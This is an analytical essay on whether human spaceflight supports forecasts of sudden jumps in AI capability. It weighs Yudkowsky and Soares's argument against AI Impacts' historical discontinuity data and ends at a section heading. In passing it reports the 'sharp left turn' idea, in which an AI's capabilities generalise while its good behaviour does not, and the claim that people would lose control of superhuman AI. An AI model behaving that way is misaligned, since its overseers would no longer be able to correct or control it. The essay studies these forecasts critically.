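# The argument from the Moon landing: does human spaceflight show that general problem-solving ability produces sudden jumps?

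## The argument and its five premises

The Moon-landing argument, which has no established name, is an inference from the history of human spaceflight to a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). In July 1969 Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon. For nearly all of our species' history people had lived by foraging, and nothing in that life favoured those who could plot a trajectory or weld a fuel tank. Yet the engineers who built the Saturn V rocket had much the same brains as those foragers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares, its president, conclude that a process can produce a general ability to solve problems while rewarding only something else, and that the results of that ability can exceed what earlier trends would suggest. They think the same will probably happen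 with AI.

Natural selection is the tendency of inherited traits to spread when the individuals that carry them leave more surviving offspring. It has no foresight, so saying that selection "rewarded" a trait is shorthand for ancestors with the trait out-reproducing those without it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard selection as one case of optimisation, which here means any process that repeatedly keeps what scores better on some measure. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is another case, because an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says that his earlier mistakes about AI became plain to him when he first grasped the concept of optimisation "in full generality".

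Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, some six or seven million years ago. Human brains are now three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains. According to *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a popular Scientific American article from 2006, a flattened human cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, would cover four sheets of typing paper, and a chimpanzee's would cover one. The article dates people who looked like us to about 200,000 years ago, though fossils described in 2017 suggest that the species as a whole is nearer 300,000 years old. Human anatomy is therefore far older than rockets. The article also argues that size is only part of the explanation and that a specialisation such as language made the difference, so even the anatomical facts leave room to argue about what changed.

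### The five premises

People who use the argument mostly state it in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. Human spaceflight broke with what the earlier record would have led an observer to predict.
2. Selection never rewarded spaceflight, so spaceflight came from a general ability that selection favoured for other reasons.
3. That general ability, more than anything else, caused the break.
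4. AI development resembles natural selection in the relevant respects.
5. One such case is good evidence about the next.

If all five premises hold, there is good reason to expect AI capability to rise suddenly above its earlier trend at some point. "General ability" means the capacity to solve problems in many domains, including domains that played no part in producing it.

Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks because the earlier record could be one of altitude, speed, payload or energy use, which all have different histories. "Broke with" is also ambiguous. It could mean a single advance worth many years of earlier progress or a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which are very different situations for someone trying to prepare for AI.

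Premise 2 combines a fact with an inference. Natural selection never favored hominins for skill at orbital mechanics, and that fact is about as secure as anything in the argument. The inference that a single general ability made rocketry possible is less secure. Toolmaking, throwing, counting and language may each have evolved for their own reasons, and rocketry may draw on all of them instead.

The third premise is about causes, and the dates cast doubt on it. If people had the ability for 200,000 years or more without reaching space, then something else must have built up in the meantime: writing, mathematics, metallurgy, and states rich enough to pay for a space programme. Someone who gives most of the credit to that accumulation can fully accept premise 2 and still reject premise 3.

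Premises 4 and 5 extend the argument from the past to the future. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has objected to premise 4 that natural selection did not favor technological ability directly, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful ability. An objection to premise 5 is that only one species is known to have built a Moon rocket.

Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubt about each one makes the whole chain doubtful. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, should give all five together about a 33% chance. A low figure would mean only that the Moon landing gives little support to the forecast of a sudden jump in AI, which could still happen for reasons unrelated to hominins.

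### The weak conclusion and the strong one

People draw a weak conclusion and a much stronger one from the Moon landing. The weak conclusion is that ability can transfer to tasks it was never selected for. The strong conclusion is that capability will at some point suddenly rise above its trend. One can consistently accept the first and reject the second, because which tasks a system can do doesn't determine how abruptly it gains the ability to do them.

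Ability can transfer to a new field without breaking a trend. Suppose a company trains a new AI system every year on software engineering and then tests it on chemistry, which the training left out. If the chemistry scores over four years are 10, 15, 21 and 28 per cent, ability has transferred but no trend has broken. Scores of 10, 11, 12 and 85 per cent would show both transfer and a broken trend. The Moon landing shows that some kind of transfer happens, but whether it resembles the first series or the second depends on premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 alone provides most of the support needed for the weak conclusion, though extending that conclusion to machines also requires a mild form of premise 4. The strong conclusion requires all five premises.

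Much of the interest in the strong conclusion comes from the debate over how fast and how smooth takeoff will be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is usually taken to start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with general ability at or above the human level. That definition combines generality with human-level ability, but a system could in principle have the first without the second. The reference page *general intelligence* raises the possibility of a mind far more general than a chimpanzee's and still weaker than a human's, and for that reason warns against treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the same idea. If such minds are possible and developers build them first, general AI could arrive well before AI achieves anything resembling a Moon landing.

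Anyone who thinks that no intermediate minds exist can reach the strong conclusion in few steps. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post with a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of Yudkowsky or Soares, argues that general intelligence is binary: a system either has it or lacks it, and those that have it are qualitatively more capable than all the rest. On that view, gaining general intelligence is itself a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares instead write that generality "admits of degrees" in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the example of game-playing programs. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, also produced excellent chess and good play at Atari video games, though they could not have fetched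 milk from a shop. Because Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree, they need some other reason to expect a sudden jump.

### How the wording developed

An early version of the argument appears in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* (MIRI), which disputes the belief that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet unless somebody built it a robot body. Yudkowsky imagines observers who have watched life evolve for eons and who see early humans, the "Squishy Things", running across the savanna. Going by evolution's usual pace, they predict that these creatures "will not fly across continents for at least another ten million years". The story illustrates premise 1, because the observers extend a past trend and are badly wrong. They were right that humans would not soon grow wings, but they wrongly assumed that a species could get into the air only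 through bodily evolution. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky credits "one trick" with curing smallpox, building aeroplanes, cultivating wheat and taming fire, and speaks of the power that "put footprints on the Moon". This is premise 3, though the essay asserts it more than it defends it.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson at length over whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. By then, the history of life had become part of an argument about how fast AI would take off. A volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collects the exchange, including Yudkowsky's essays "Surprised by Brains" and "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" and Hanson's "AI Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff).

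The Moon itself came back in 2017 for a more modest purpose. The AI researcher François Chollet had written that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that a human mind specialises in being human much as an octopus's specialises in being an octopus. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that humans solve a much more general problem, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". He did not claim that human ability is unlimited. A brain keeps working on the Moon, he wrote, because the Moon still has a good deal in common with the Earth, including the fact that past observations are a guide to future ones. He also said that he was only testing Chollet's reasoning and was not trying to carry the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Taken by itself, the octopus sentence supports the weak conclusion and nothing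 more. (Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" also involves a Moon shot, but it makes a different point, about the difficulty of aiming an AI at a chosen goal.)

Soares states the strong conclusion explicitly in a 2022 post. He expects some team to build an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers". Some readers may instead expect gradual progress, with some larger organisation always holding a slightly weaker AI that keeps the leader in check. Soares replies that in the one real example of intelligence being developed, the new species "sharply kinked" the ecosystem's curves for various measurable capabilities. With their machines,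 humans far outperform other animals on "airspeed", "altitude", and "cargo carrying capacity".

That short passage contains nearly the whole argument, including its weak points. "The one real example" is an admission that premise 5 rests on a single case. "Using machines" brings in everything that came between the brain and the rocket. A kink, read literally, is a change in a curve's slope, which is a smaller claim than a jump from one level to another. Comparing humans with other animals shows that a gap exists today, but not how quickly it opened. Soares lists the replies he usually hears: that natural selection was not optimising very intelligently (an objection to premise 4), that humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend (premise 1), and that the decisive thing may have been the invention of culture (premise 3). He declines to argue with them in the post, so it offers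 little defence of the premises.

Soares's main purpose was to describe what he called the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's capabilities begin to work far outside its training while its good behaviour does not. He says he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to become smarter. Humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. A person could accept either half of Soares's claim without the other, and the Moon landing bears only on the half about capabilities. For the half about behaviour, he relies on the separate observation that humans invented contraception even though selection had shaped their desires through reproduction.

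*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) restates the argument, and its online supplement gives the most detailed version. The book's central claim, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports it, is that by default people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power", according to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1*. In one of the book's parables, gods compete through the species they have made. *The end is nigh*, a hostile review by the journalist James Ball (2025), recounts how an "obscure ape god" announces two million years ago that he has already won, although it will take "a few more moves". The parable treats the outcome as settled once thought arrives, which is a very strong version of premise 3. Ball complains that the book skips over the route from present systems to the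 much more advanced AI it warns about, which premise 4 would have to explain.

In the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add a mechanism. They accept that hominin brains grew slowly, "one step at a time", and that humans have no special engineering module. They explain the abrupt result as a threshold effect, in which a small change in a cause produces a very large change in the outcome, and they illustrate it with nuclear fission. If there are a million neutrons at first and each gives rise on average to 0.99 new ones, about 43 are left after a thousand generations. If each gives rise to 1.01, a 2% difference under the same physics, there are about 21 billion. They suggest that something similar separates chimpanzees from humans, and that "if it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too".

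This argument is better than the ones before it because it doesn't need a sudden change in the brain, but that also makes it harder to use as a forecast. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* says that nobody could have told from the brains alone which primate society would end up walking on the Moon, and that nobody can tell where the thresholds for AI lie. Size is no guide either. The notes to the thresholds page put GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and give an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in four years, or five fourfold steps, each nominally comparable to the step from chimpanzee to human. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the crucial change in hominins may have been the ability to communicate, and that this threshold may have no counterpart in AI because AI systems had some knowledge of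 language and science from the outset.

The central claim of their book does not depend on the answer. It requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, quickly or slowly, and thresholds matter to them mainly as a reason to act early. Waiting for clear signs, they write, would be like watching early hominins make fire and asking to be woken when they were halfway to the Moon, since hominins took millions of years to get halfway and two days to do the rest. Two days is about right for the second half of Apollo 11's trip to the Moon, but the first half took only about a day from launch, and the rocket followed decades of smaller ones.

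## What a discontinuous jump is, and whether spaceflight was one

Premise 1 claims that human spaceflight broke with the earlier record, and the decades of smaller rockets before Apollo 11 bear directly on that claim. Judging it requires a definition of a break and historical records to apply the definition to. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, has worked on both. From about 2015 to 2019, Katja Grace and her colleagues there searched the history of technology for sudden leaps, partly to learn how surprising a leap in AI should be.

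### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives far ahead of the extrapolated trend, and gives its size in years. The size is the gain over the last record, divided by the yearly rate at which the record had been rising, minus the years since the last record. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new device that scores 800 has delivered 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It calls a jump robust if it judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

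AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* notes that the subtraction gives a jump of zero if a hundred years pass without progress and all the progress expected in that time then arrives at once.

A discontinuous jump here is a jump between entries in a list of altitude records, with one entry per flight, rather than a discontinuity in the mathematical sense. *Historic trends in altitude* (AI Impacts, 2018) points out that altitude measured finely enough never jumps, because anything that climbs from 3,000 m to 6,000 m passes through every height in between.

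The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve the researcher draws through the earlier records. Say a flight raises the altitude record from 3,000 m to 6,000 m. If the record had been rising by 100 m a year, the extra 3,000 m is 30 years of progress. If it had been rising by 5% a year, it would have doubled in about 14 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 14.2). If the old record had stood for four years, those years are subtracted, which leaves a jump of 26 years on the straight line and about 10 on the exponential curve. The 10-year jump barely counts as a discontinuity. AI Impacts chooses between the two shapes by eye, leans towards the exponential when the case is unclear, and mostly doesn't look for curves that fit better.

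A jump sometimes looks much smaller when it is measured against a curve that fits past progress better. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was around 400 years early. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, roughly along a hyperbola, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

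So a curve can be very steep without containing a jump. A quantity that grows by 5% a year for two centuries ends up about 17,000 times larger, but no single year's growth would have surprised an observer who had identified the trend.

A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with or without a jump at the start. Airspeed records had both. On 10 March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, flew at 1,132 mph, which according to The Engineer was 37% above the previous record, a gain of roughly 306 mph. Records had been rising by about 16 mph a year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) counts the flight as a 19-year jump, the only one above ten years between 1903 and 1976. Records then rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965. For a forecaster in 1956, the change of slope mattered more than the jump, because it made the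 old rate useless for predicting later records. After a jump alone, the old rate would still have been a fair guide to progress from the new, higher starting point.

### Christiano's doubling test

AI progress has no single measure like distance or speed, so Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, framed the dispute about takeoff in terms of world output, the value of everything the world economy produces. He calls takeoff slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

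A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now. Suppose growth runs at 3%, then 8%, then 20% for four years, and then 100%. The four years at 20% multiply output by 2.07, so the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, though it wouldn't seem slow to people living through it. If growth goes from 5% one year to 100% the next, the takeoff is fast, because no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. AI Impacts instead looks for a single large step.

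AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general version of the test to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. The researchers looked for any period in which output doubled without having doubled before in four times that length or less. They found two, though the data for both are very thin. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, which is also one of the accelerations in Robin Hanson's history of economic growth. No later doubling qualifies, which is what matters for premise 1. Growth counts as slow by this test even during the Industrial Revolution and the century of aeroplanes and rockets.

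Yudkowsky doesn't think world output is a good place to look for a jump. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which records his comments on Christiano's post and a conversation that followed, he says he mainly expects growth of about 5% a year to continue until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", and he is happy to predict that output won't double within four years before then. He argues that regulation and slow adoption can keep a capable AI from showing up in the economy until it is capable enough to get around them. That is a fair complaint about the measure, but if output may not reflect the most important change in history until the last moment, its smoothness in the 1960s is little evidence about Apollo either way, and the case for a break has to rest on some other record.

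### How often technologies jump

Grace and her colleagues collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, some from readers responding to a bounty offer, and some from web image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They followed no formal procedure and deliberately favoured cases that looked likely to contain a jump. They managed to examine 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths.

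Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had at least one that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten events that produced the large robust jumps. The oldest is the Pyramid of Djoser, which stood 62.5 m high around 2650 BC, after the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 m to 13 m. The others are the Great Eastern, the two transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, the George Washington Bridge in 1931, nuclear weapons in 1945, the intercontinental missile in 1957, and a ceramic superconductor in 1987. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, with a jump that AI Impacts puts at some 7,000 years. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to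 twice its power, and the first atomic bombs had around 4,500 times its power.

Several of the ten depend on a threshold in some other quantity. Aeroplanes got faster year by year from 1903, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one had the range to make it without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record rose about fourfold at once, because it now reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed. The missile is an even clearer case, because an unpowered projectile must start at something like 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so any ballistic missile that gets across must break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace notes that somebody watching rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have forecast this.

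On average, each trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years of data. These jumps made up about 1.4% of new records but about 14% of the progress in the average trend. Because the researchers deliberately looked for trends with jumps, they treat these figures as roughly an upper bound for technology in general. Grace would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three events from the list of ten. An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it caused a large jump. Penicillin caused no visible jump in American syphilis deaths, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate and doubtful one in cotton cleaned per worker. Neither of the two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years.

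Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is often the first sign of faster progress. That pattern is closer to what Soares's word "kinked" implies than to a one-off leap.

### Altitude records from balloons to Apollo 8

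The ten events include no crewed spacecraft. When Grace wrote in 2020, AI Impacts had studied altitude for objects of any kind, but not for people separately. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) added a series for people. The table shows both series.

| Year | Record | Height | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 km | 1,032 years |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.3 km | 1,693 years |
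| 1918 | Paris gun | 42.3 km | 227 years |
| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 km | 120 years |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 km | 11 years |
| 1957 | Metal pellets, a day after launch | 864,000 km | 35 years |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin (record for people) | 327 km | 23 years |
| 1968 | Apollo 8 (record for people) | 377,349 km | 5 years |

The two balloons have the biggest numbers but the weakest evidence. Nobody wrote down altitude records before the 1780s, so AI Impacts had to estimate the earlier trend from the height of a good stone's throw (25 m), guesses about ancient kites, and debris that an exploding gunpowder store threw perhaps 2.5 km into the air in 1280. The V-2, the German missile of the Second World War, doesn't count as robust either, but the Paris gun does. This German cannon of the First World War could shell Paris from 75 miles away, though its shells were small, its accuracy was poor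 and its barrel needed constant replacement. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had wanted one. If so, the largest clear jump in the history of altitude reflects a sudden demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians more than a sudden advance in ability.

Spaceflight is a weaker example. Gagarin, the first person in space, orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961 and reached 327 km. Rocket aircraft had raised the altitude record for people from 24 km to 51 km over the previous ten years, and at that pace he was 23 years early. The newest of those aircraft, the American X-15, had been improving faster than its predecessors, and extrapolating from it alone would make Gagarin only 5 years early. AI Impacts prefers the longer trend, which is reasonable because the X-15 had set just two records by then. The 23-year figure also depends partly on luck. NASA added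 a test flight in March 1961, which delayed Alan Shepard's first trip to space until 5 May, when he reached 187 km. If Shepard had gone first, the 23-year jump would have split into jumps of roughly 16 and 7 years.

Apollo 8, which carried three astronauts round the Moon in December 1968, shows how much the measured size of a jump can depend on the trend chosen. Three flights between 1964 and 1966 had raised the record distance from Earth from 336 km to 1,369 km, doubling it about every eleven months. Apollo 8 multiplied the record by 276, or about eight doublings, which would have taken nearly eight years at that rate. It happened in a little over two, so the jump was about 5 years ahead of the trend. Including Gagarin's flight in the trend lengthens the doubling time to 2.6 years and the jump to 19. A straight line through the three flights would make the jump about 700 years. AI Impacts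 settles on 5 and doesn't regard Apollo 8 as a robust jump. The exponential is a better choice than the straight line because the three records curve upwards, but three flights in two years are weak evidence of a trend, and 5 years may understate a 276-fold increase.

Physics explains much of that increase. Ignore the air, and a projectile that leaves the ground at speed v coasts up to a height

h = R × v² ÷ (u² − v²)

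where R is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 km, and u is escape velocity, about 11.2 km a second. At half of escape velocity the projectile gets to about 2,100 km. At 90% it gets to 27,000 km and at 99% to 314,000 km, and slightly more than that is enough for the Moon. Going a tenth of the way takes about 93% of the speed needed to go the whole way. Engineers who make their rockets faster at a steady pace will therefore see altitude creep up for years and then shoot away.

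The pattern is quite different for speed, where Gagarin's flight made the biggest jump. The fastest X-15 flight before his reached about 1.3 km a second, and he orbited at 7.8, six times as fast. That jump equals around 17 years of progress on an exponential trend from the first supersonic flight in 1947. The fastest of the three later flights reached about 8.0 km a second, and Apollo 8 left for the Moon at about 10.8, which raised the record by only about a third.

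The sharp rise in altitude near escape velocity is a threshold effect, like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky and Soares's fission example. It helps their case by showing that steady progress in one quantity can produce a sudden jump in another. But this jump comes from the way Earth's gravity weakens with distance. Any species that built steadily faster rockets would have seen the same jump, however its brain had evolved, so it's poor evidence that general ability produces jumps.

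### The road to Apollo

The engineering behind spaceflight developed step by step. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic theory in 1903, including the equation that links a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel. In a paper published in 1920, the American physicist Robert Goddard suggested that a rocket could carry flash powder to the Moon, where astronomers would see it go off. Hermann Oberth's German book on rockets for interplanetary travel followed in 1923 and inspired a generation of amateurs. In March 1926 Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 12 m.

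Wernher von Braun, one of the amateurs Oberth inspired, went to work for the German army in 1932. The army wanted rockets partly because the Treaty of Versailles barred it from having another Paris gun. Von Braun's team first flew the V-2 successfully in October 1942, and in June 1944 a V-2 became the first object to cross the 100 km line that now conventionally marks the edge of space. After the war the United States and the Soviet Union each took V-2 parts and German engineers. In 1949 the Americans put a small second rocket on top of a V-2 and reached about 390 km. AI Impacts found no surprising progress in altitude between 1946 and 1957.

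Whether a machine counts as a discontinuous jump can depend on what one measures. In August 1957 Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, and in October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Neither appears among the jumps in altitude, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* scores the R-7 as a jump of about 500 years in the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. A version of the R-7 with an extra stage later carried Gagarin.

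Objects reached the Moon well before people did. Twelve days after Sputnik's launch, the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used explosive charges on a rocket to fire small metal pellets out of the Earth's gravity. AI Impacts' rather uncertain estimate is that they were more than twice as far away as the Moon within a day. The American probe Pioneer 1 got about 30% of the way to the Moon in October 1958 and fell back. The Soviet Luna 1 flew past the Moon in January 1959, Luna 2 hit it that September, and Luna 3 photographed its far side in October. Luna 9 made the first soft landing in February 1966.

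NASA conceived Apollo in 1960, and President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit to a landing by the end of the decade. Crews learned to meet and dock with another craft in orbit on the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966. A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967. The Saturn V first flew, without a crew, that November. Four crewed flights in eight months then tested the remaining steps: Apollo 7 flew in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 flew around the Moon, Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 took the lander to about 15 km above the lunar surface. That left only the last 15 km for Apollo 11 to do for the first time.

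Apollo cost $25.4 billion at the time, or about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. In 1964 and 1965 NASA took about 4% of all federal spending, and some 400,000 people worked on the programme. Grace puts the whole Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Part of the speed of the 1960s came from this spending, and progress stopped when the money ran out. Apollo 13 took its crew 400,171 km from the Earth in 1970, the last Apollo crew came home in December 1972, and nobody left low Earth orbit again until Artemis II flew round the Moon in April 2026. Jumps in other records have also been followed by long periods without progress. Grace notes that after the great pyramids nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

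### Two timescales

On an evolutionary timescale, the steps are too close together to distinguish. If the seven million years or so since the hominin line split from the chimpanzee line were compressed into one day, the time from the first balloon flight in 1783 to the Moon landing would be a little over two seconds. An observer who checked the altitude record every ten thousand years would find thrown stones and perhaps arrows at one check and people on the Moon at the next. Yudkowsky's imaginary observers of the early humans are in roughly this position, and they would be right to call what they saw a jump.

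An observer who read the newspapers would not have seen the Moon landing as a sudden jump. By 1961 they would have known about the satellites, the probes, and the public promise to land by a deadline.

Yudkowsky replies to people who point to such precursors that one can always be found, but that a precursor with most of the technology need not have even a tenth of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, and it had no practical use. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes up a human brain, and asks, "Where's the chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon?"

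As an argument about species, this is hard to dispute, since no other animal has built a spacecraft. But the comparison skips the intermediate stages because all of them belonged to one species. Balloonists, the builders of the V-2 and the crew of Gemini 11 were human too, and Pioneer 1 did get more than 10% of the way to the Moon. If each stage had belonged to a separate species that still existed, there would be no apparent gap. Yudkowsky partly grants this in the same exchange. He says that human brains needed extra "cognitive tech" to get from flint axes to nuclear plants, and that it could arrive very fast relative to the time evolution needs to alter a brain. That claim is about the evolutionary timescale, and it leaves open how much of the advance came from the brain and how much from accumulated culture.

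### Machines against animals

As evidence for a break, Soares compares humans with other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Human-built machines far exceed animals on all three. The fastest peregrine falcon on record dived at a little under 400 km an hour, while the crew of Apollo 10 returned to Earth at nearly 40,000 km an hour. A vulture once hit an airliner at about 11 km, apparently the highest altitude recorded for a bird, and Apollo 8 went more than 30,000 times higher. The largest eagles can lift a few kilograms, while a Saturn V could put about 140 tonnes into low orbit.

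All three are things that people badly wanted from aircraft and rockets. Machines do less well on distance flown per unit of energy, a measure on which animals had more reason to do well. According to AI Impacts (2020, updated 2022), a monarch butterfly flies between 100,000 and 600,000 m on a kilojoule. A Boeing 747 flies 2 mm, and the best machine in the comparison, a very light solar-powered drone called the Airbus Zephyr S, flies 1,490 m. The butterfly is ahead of the drone by a factor of about 200.

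The butterfly leads largely because it weighs about half a gram. If distance is multiplied by the weight moved, the Zephyr beats the wandering albatross, the best of the animals, by a factor of about 40 to 80. The earlier version, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), left the Zephyr out and had the albatross ahead of the best machine, a 747, by a factor of two to eight. Adding one aircraft therefore changed which side was ahead. AI Impacts calls its comparison weak evidence, with only two animals in it and no entry built purely for these measures, so it can't show that evolution produces better designs than engineers do. It does show that humans are "far beyond the other animals" in some kinds of flight performance but not in others, and that airspeed, altitude and cargo are measures that favour humans.

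### What survives of premise 1

Premise 1 is true if it means that an observer who knew only the pace of biological evolution would have been badly wrong about human flight. Read that way, it is about as well supported as the premise that natural selection never favored skill at rocketry.

The argument is much weaker as a claim about a jump in AI Impacts' sense. The best candidate in human spaceflight is Gagarin's orbit, a jump of 23 years of progress, or 5 if one accepts the X-15 record. The Moon landing hardly raised the altitude record, because Apollo 8 had flown to the Moon seven months earlier. The Paris gun and the R-7 produced larger jumps, but those owe more to military demand and the physics of missiles than to general ability.

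A change of slope is easier to defend. Altitude records rose far faster after 1783 than in the millennia before, and the rise lasted until about 1970, though with long pauses (no person set a new record between 1935 and 1951). If AI follows that example, it will go through a period of much faster progress made up of many visible steps. A jump that catches people unprepared would also require AI to go through its equivalents of the balloon and the V-2 in months instead of decades. That may happen, since computers are fast and AI developers don't have to wait for advances in metallurgy, but altitude records can't support that claim about AI.

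## Solving problems that evolution never posed

Altitude records show how fast people got away from the Earth, but they don't explain how a species of foragers became able to build rockets. According to Premise 2, natural selection favoured a general problem-solving ability for reasons unrelated to spaceflight, and people later used it to reach space. It is unclear whether this was one ability or several, and some AI researchers deny that humans have a general ability.

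### Handaxes and theorems

Selection for one task can produce ability at another if the two have enough in common. Yudkowsky debated how much different tasks have in common in a September 2021 written dialogue with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was about controlling advanced AI. Yudkowsky's example is a system trained to drive red cars. Almost everything it needs for that, such as steering and judging gaps in traffic, works just as well in a blue car. The system will therefore be able to drive blue cars "whether you like it or not", even if it has never been in one.

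Paint has nothing to do with driving, so the transfer here is obvious. It is much less obvious that chipping a handaxe and proving a theorem are related in the same way. Yudkowsky believes they are, and says that people prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about "chipped handaxes and other humans". He admits that he has had little luck explaining what the shared patterns are. Two are easy to guess, and rocket engineers use both all the time. A toolmaker who wants a sharp edge must first prepare a surface to strike, just as a mathematician proves smaller theorems on the way to a big one. Someone who asks what a rival would do if provoked is supposing something and following the consequences, which is also how a proof by contradiction works.

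Yudkowsky also argues from anatomy. The human brain has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet people design cars. This rules out a dedicated organ for car design, which was never likely because cars are less than 150 years old. It doesn't show that people design cars with a single ability, since they may be combining eyesight, manual skill, arithmetic and language, each with its own history. Ngo raises this worry in the dialogue. He says that as long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind human abilities, people will tend to "lump them together as one thing". Yudkowsky agrees that this bias exists (someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind that could hear could also see), but he thinks Ngo has the opposite bias and imagines abilities to be more separate than they are.

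Some researchers have proposed links between early toolmaking and modern science. *The cerebellum-driven social basis of mathematics* sets out Vandervert's hypothesis that mathematics grew out of some 1.7 million years of learning from one another how to make stone tools. On this account, the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement, built models of which actions lead to which results, and inner speech later turned these models into knowledge of patterns. *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* instead proposes a "toolbox" of mental abilities. On this view, people needed logical reasoning to plan for food cycles and make lunar calendars, and abstraction to make tools and shelters, and they later used both for calculus. These ideas are hard to test because fossils don't preserve reasoning. The toolbox is enough to explain how foragers' descendants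 could do rocket science, but it involves several causes, whereas premise 3 of the Moon-landing argument requires a single one.

Selection might also have favoured breadth itself. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises the theory of the "cognitive niche", which holds that humans get by in many environments mainly by thinking. On this theory, "improvisational intelligence" takes a lot of resources to maintain, but the many different solutions it produced made up for that. Ngo adds that genes carry almost nothing of what parents have learned, so every child has to work out the world afresh. He argues that individual people would have been much worse at new tasks if genes had carried more, and Yudkowsky agrees.

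### Chollet's case against general intelligence

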